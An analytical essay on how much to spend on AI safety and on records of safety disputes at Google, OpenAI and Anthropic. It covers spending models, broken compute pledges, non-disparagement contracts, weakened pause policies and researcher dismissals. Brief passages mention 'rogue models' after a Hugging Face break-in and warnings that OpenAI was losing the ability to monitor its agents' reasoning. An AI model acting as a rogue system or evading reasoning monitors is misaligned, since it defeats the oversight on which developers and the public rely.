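Judging how far safety spending falls short requires some estimate of the right amount. Economists usually start with the value of a statistical life, which Platypus Economics explains with an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules. Airbags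 cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, which is well below that value.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) applied the same method to AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than America's annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could reasonably pay 5 to 10% of their income every year to remove it.

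Money will not remove all of it, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, adjusts for how well the spending works. If $s$ is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) to spend, his rule is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption and is about 180 for an American. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

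In his full model, spending reduces the risk along the same kind of curve as in the developer example, but part of the risk can't be removed. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today.

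| Change from the main case | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from ranges around the main case. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on safety was 8.1%. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of runs, but it was zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

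One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, hundreds of times what Western donors give to AI safety. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes in general, even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the far future.

Jones takes it as given that somebody will build advanced AI. He had examined whether to build it in an earlier paper. Platypus Economics works through a case in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years people would be about 45 times richer, but there is a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe would have happened by then. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra wealth, that gamble is worth taking, but it is a terrible one if more wealth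 eventually stops improving life very much. Jones wrote both papers before he went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

### A third of research budgets

Other proposals set a share of AI spending instead of a share of the economy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Anthropic's 6% of research computing, in the one week it reported, is well below both figures.

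A fixed share for safety is easier to defend than an amount that depends on the probability of extinction, and it makes safety work grow along with capabilities research. But someone has to decide what counts as safety, and a company under pressure to meet a target would have an incentive to define it broadly.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking money or computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule, while taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait. In the paper's main scenario, diverting computing power from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Early spending works best because what researchers learn protects every later model.

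That scenario has only one lab. In Gan's racing model, when three labs must devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they raise the share for capabilities research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it falls to 4%. If the real race resembles the model, requiring a safety share alone would help, but much less than its supporters might hope.

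### Unknown odds and doubtful returns

The most obvious objection to Jones's calculation is that nobody knows the risk. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari praised the paper as bold but pointed to "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones agrees he can't say exactly what the right figure is.

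In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk can depend on whose forecast is used. The 2022 forecasting tournament's median estimates of extinction risk from AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.4% per decade from AI experts and 0.05% from superforecasters. With Jones's other main-case assumptions unchanged, the best amount is about 5% of GDP a year at the experts' figure. It is zero at the superforecasters' figure, as it is for any risk below about 0.25%. An even spread is a crude assumption, and counting deaths short of extinction would raise both risk figures. Still, a reader who trusts the superforecasters can accept Jones's reasoning but reject his conclusion.

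People who cannot tell whether the risk is 0.05% or 2% would be wrong to treat it as zero and spend nothing, and the possible losses are far larger than the possible waste. But this argument supports starting to spend and learning from the results more clearly than it supports spending any particular share of GDP. It also extends the value of a statistical life beyond the small personal risks it is estimated from, to the death of everybody at once.

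The other objection is that money may not buy much safety. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but nobody has measured such an effect. Spending 1% of American GDP would amount to about $260 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field. No field could absorb that quickly, although some of it could pay for computing power, computer security or defences against engineered diseases.

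Even in Jones's pessimistic cases, optimal safety spending is above 5% of GDP, so only severe doubts about effectiveness would justify present levels. Optimal spending would fall to zero if each dollar were one-fifth as effective as in the main case and the risk were also half as large.

Poorly targeted funding could increase the danger, for example by paying for capabilities research labelled as safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) modelled subsidies to competing developers and found that helping one that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, while helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes everyone less safe. A donor would have to judge how much more careful a developer is than its rivals before seeing how it behaves once it is ahead.

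## Records from inside AI companies

If the race models are right, we should expect a developer to keep its safety promises until they start to cost money or cause delays, and then to weaken them. Case records can show whether companies do this. But the people who describe these cases usually have a stake in them, and companies rarely publish the documents that would settle a dispute.

### Google's Ethical AI team

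Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a small group at Google that studied the social effects of AI. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the energy large language models use, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

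Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet her conditions. In December Google said it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before the deadline and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

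The paper, the email and the missed deadline all played a part, so the case does not show that Google punished Gebru for her conclusions. Reuters found clearer evidence of commercial pressure that December. It reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers at least three times not to show its technology in a negative light. Such a rule affects many papers, regardless of what managers think of the people who write them.

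### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had broken up what was left of the team, about 25 people.

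Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. *The New Yorker* later put the team's real share at 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's report that when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic.

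OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of its promise. Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 5% a year, or 1 or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth, which would fit what the team reportedly received. OpenAI had also promised the 20% for work on the problem, not specifically for this team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But Murati's reported remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver the rest later, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

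Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by thanking him and saying they wanted to rely more on rigorous tests of models under development than on theories about future ones. People who care equally about safety can disagree about this approach, so the team's end does not by itself prove indifference. But OpenAI's public promise, which had no agreed way of being measured, gave the team little help in competing for chips.

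Internal politics may also have played a part. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost the fight that followed. One said it had existed from the start, which would suggest a longer-standing cause than the two men's quarrel. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

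OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that two successive heads of the team responsible for catastrophic risks moved to other work within about a year. The company said it had consolidated safety governance under one committee. In February 2026 OpenAI closed a team meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Fast-growing companies reorganise often, so these changes mean little without information about what the new teams could do that the old ones could not.

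### Agreements not to criticise

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned, which often make up most of an employee's pay at such companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in spring 2024 because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, refused to sign, although he said the shares were about 85% of his family's wealth.

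Altman apologised after the news site Vox revealed the terms. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reported that Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them, though this does not prove that he had read every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

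This is one of the better-documented cases because the evidence is a contract rather than someone's memory of a meeting. The contract also affects how to read the other cases, since before May 2024 a former employee's silence might have meant either satisfaction or a signed agreement. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a judge to hear their complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission (Fortune, 2025). The old agreement would have forbidden anyone who had signed it from making this complaint.

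On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, knew a great deal about their systems' dangers that outsiders did not, and had little duty to share it. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks don't involve any. The signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They agreed to protect trade secrets, and to publish confidential information about risks only where no adequate anonymous process existed.

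Eleven of the thirteen signatories of the open letter were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards, and the company said it would pause if those were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it removed this commitment. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and several of the stricter measures are now only recommendations.

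Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's main reason for narrowing the pledge: if one company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low. But passing them did not show that the danger was high, and a laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the end. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers were clear, but they had moved slowly.

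In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version had an exception for extreme emergencies. From the second version on, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old rules also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

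Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, preferring an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and said it would try to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost was similar. Williams and Freund still worried that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work, and that it had not lobbied for binding rules as strongly as its own argument that only collective action would be enough implied it should. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

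Few companies have described the logic of a race as openly as Anthropic did while acting on it. Its policy change fits the models of competition well, but Anthropic made the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its policy over any AI system. Nobody therefore knows whether it would have paused under the old rules.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, outside experts said OpenAI's models might have passed a danger level at which the company's own policy required a halt (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). In August, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Competition therefore does not rule out every pause. But this one was short, and it came when the public and the authorities were watching, so continuing to train would also have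 hurt the company.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute has an outside panel grade AI companies on safety, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the July results.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety policies | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
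| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Seven reviewers used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in. The last column covers plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's.

The grades reflect the panel's standards as well as the companies' conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, and a secretive company may do more than it reveals. Mistral objected that the method penalises firms that publish their models' weights so that customers can add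 their own safeguards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* says that good scores for disclosure do not show how a model will behave in use.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made their conditions depend on what competitors did. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies. Four rivals making similar changes suggests a shared cause more strongly than any single case does. They could have copied one another, but OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival as early as April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise.

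### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

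Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure the researchers worked under, but did not call it fake.

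Neither company commented immediately, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. But Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models was low.

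Coxon's account of Anthropic is close to what the race models assume, and he worked among the people he describes. But it is still one man's view of his colleagues' motives. An employee who stays for the salary, or because the work is fascinating, may also say that somebody worse would take over if the company stopped, and either reason would lead them to stay. Hubinger's reply does rule out the explanation that only people ignorant of the danger remain.

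### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says managers told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

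Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking company secrets. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the three researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI gives a different account. Its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. They also said the company was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, according to the full statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

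OpenAI has not said what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Public posts collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* support the company a little. Before the dismissals, Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism for some time. However, the researchers' complaint is mainly about contact with outsiders who could check the company's claims, and such contact may worry managers more than gloomy posts do.

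Companies have given this reason before. Google accused Mitchell of mishandling files, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed two researchers with ties to Sutskever's team in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Confidentiality may be a pretext for removing critics, but people who work with outside investigators also have more chances to break confidentiality rules than people who train models. Records of how OpenAI treats similar breaches by capabilities researchers would help show which explanation is right. Either way, a safety researcher who does not know what the three did wrong has reason to avoid METR.

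### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so safety-minded people should be among those who build it. It says a company that falls behind loses the ability to study the most capable models and to influence everyone else. Anthropic used the same argument against pausing AI development while others continued.

Anthropic has some evidence for this. Its 2023 policy led it to build filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic, and they describe these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Frontier developers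 also employ many safety researchers. Glass.ai, using a broad definition, counted 373 at four companies.

Those employees give careful companies an advantage that the race models leave out. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024, and Leike went there too. If good researchers prefer employers they trust, a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, and losing that reputation makes recruiting much harder.

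A company can use the argument to justify any speed as long as some rival might be less careful, and each leading company can say this of the others. METR's work shows that people can study a frontier developer's models without working there, if the developer gives them access. The argument therefore supports giving safety researchers access to the best models more than it supports building the next one quickly.

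### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some warnings about AI come from employees rather than executives, and some could embarrass the company. Sceptics say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful or to win rules that suit them, but those motives would not fully explain such warnings. Hubinger said publicly that his employer did not yet have a plan for the problem it exists to solve, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google team designing faster AI chips because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Coxon wrote that he had heard executives express fears in private that they tone down in the press.

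Mowshowitz points out that when Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with AI company staff about extinction, most were with former employees, because companies discourage current ones from discussing it. If companies were using fear to advertise, they would want their staff to talk, and OpenAI would probably have had a better answer when *The New Yorker* asked for interviews with researchers on existential safety. According to Tech Brew, a representative said, "That's not, like, a thing."

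Executives may still choose when to mention a danger they sincerely believe in. Altman warned of extinction in 2015, when OpenAI's founders were recruiting researchers with the promise of a safer kind of laboratory. His 2025 essay on superintelligence was cheerful. Mowshowitz thinks Altman stressed the risks when that helped him and played them down when it did not. Leike called the 20% pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI's safety promises thus helped it keep staff, an audience that people usually overlook when they accuse AI companies of marketing.

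The evidence is consistent with fear that is sincere but also used selectively. It does not show that the fear is justified, since people who work closely together can talk one another into alarm or complacency. Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" is also too broad. According to Axios, most people at these companies were still confident in February 2026 that they could steer the technology without great harm to society.

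### Universities and industry

Critics outside the companies often depend on them too. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

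In 2021 the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average university model. Non-defence US government agencies spent about $1.5 billion on academic AI research that year, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Companies also fund work inside universities. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

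The Abdallas compared this with tobacco companies' support for health research, but they counted who had received money and did not test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Studies of research topics come closer to testing for influence. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and two colleagues found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of subjects than academic ones. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on ethics, social effects and health. A later study by Ahmed and others found that most AI firms published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI.

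These results seem to conflict with the count by Strauss and colleagues, in which companies gave safety a larger share of their papers than universities did. The difference is mostly in subject, since companies leave most research on bias to universities. Industry's growing role in research may therefore change which harms researchers study more than how many researchers study harm.

None of this proves that company money changes what people work on, because companies hire selectively. A study of researchers' careers by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that deep learning specialists were more likely than others to leave universities for industry. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from who moves rather than from what employers tell them to do. Following the same professors before and after their first company grant would separate the two effects better.

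Access may matter as much as money. Outsiders can test a commercial model only on its owner's terms. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who looked for flaws in good faith. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use his dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR.

### Quiet successes and quiet failures

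Any collection of published cases will contain too many departures, because a researcher who resigns in protest can reach 100 million people in a night, while the public usually never hears about one who persuades a manager to delay a release. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of advanced AI had left by August 2024. This is better evidence than anecdotes, but it still needs to be compared with turnover in other departments, and those who moved to Anthropic did not leave the field.

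When AI companies hold back, the public tends to notice only after they stop. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* argues that AI companies had mostly avoided training methods that make a model more capable but harder to understand. These methods drew wide attention in 2026 because OpenAI had reportedly used one for its Astra model. Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and said it held the chatbot back partly to avoid starting a race. Few people outside the company knew at the time.

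Failures can also stay hidden. According to *The New Yorker*, Microsoft once released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during hours of briefings. A board member found out from an employee who stopped her as she was leaving a meeting. Nobody can say how many such failures there are for each decision to hold something back, so the published record could make the companies look better or worse than they are.

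Regulators could reduce the problem by asking every frontier developer for the same figures each year, including how much computing power its safety teams requested and received, how many releases it delayed over safety concerns, and how many safety staff left compared with other researchers. A company that had often held back would then have evidence of it.
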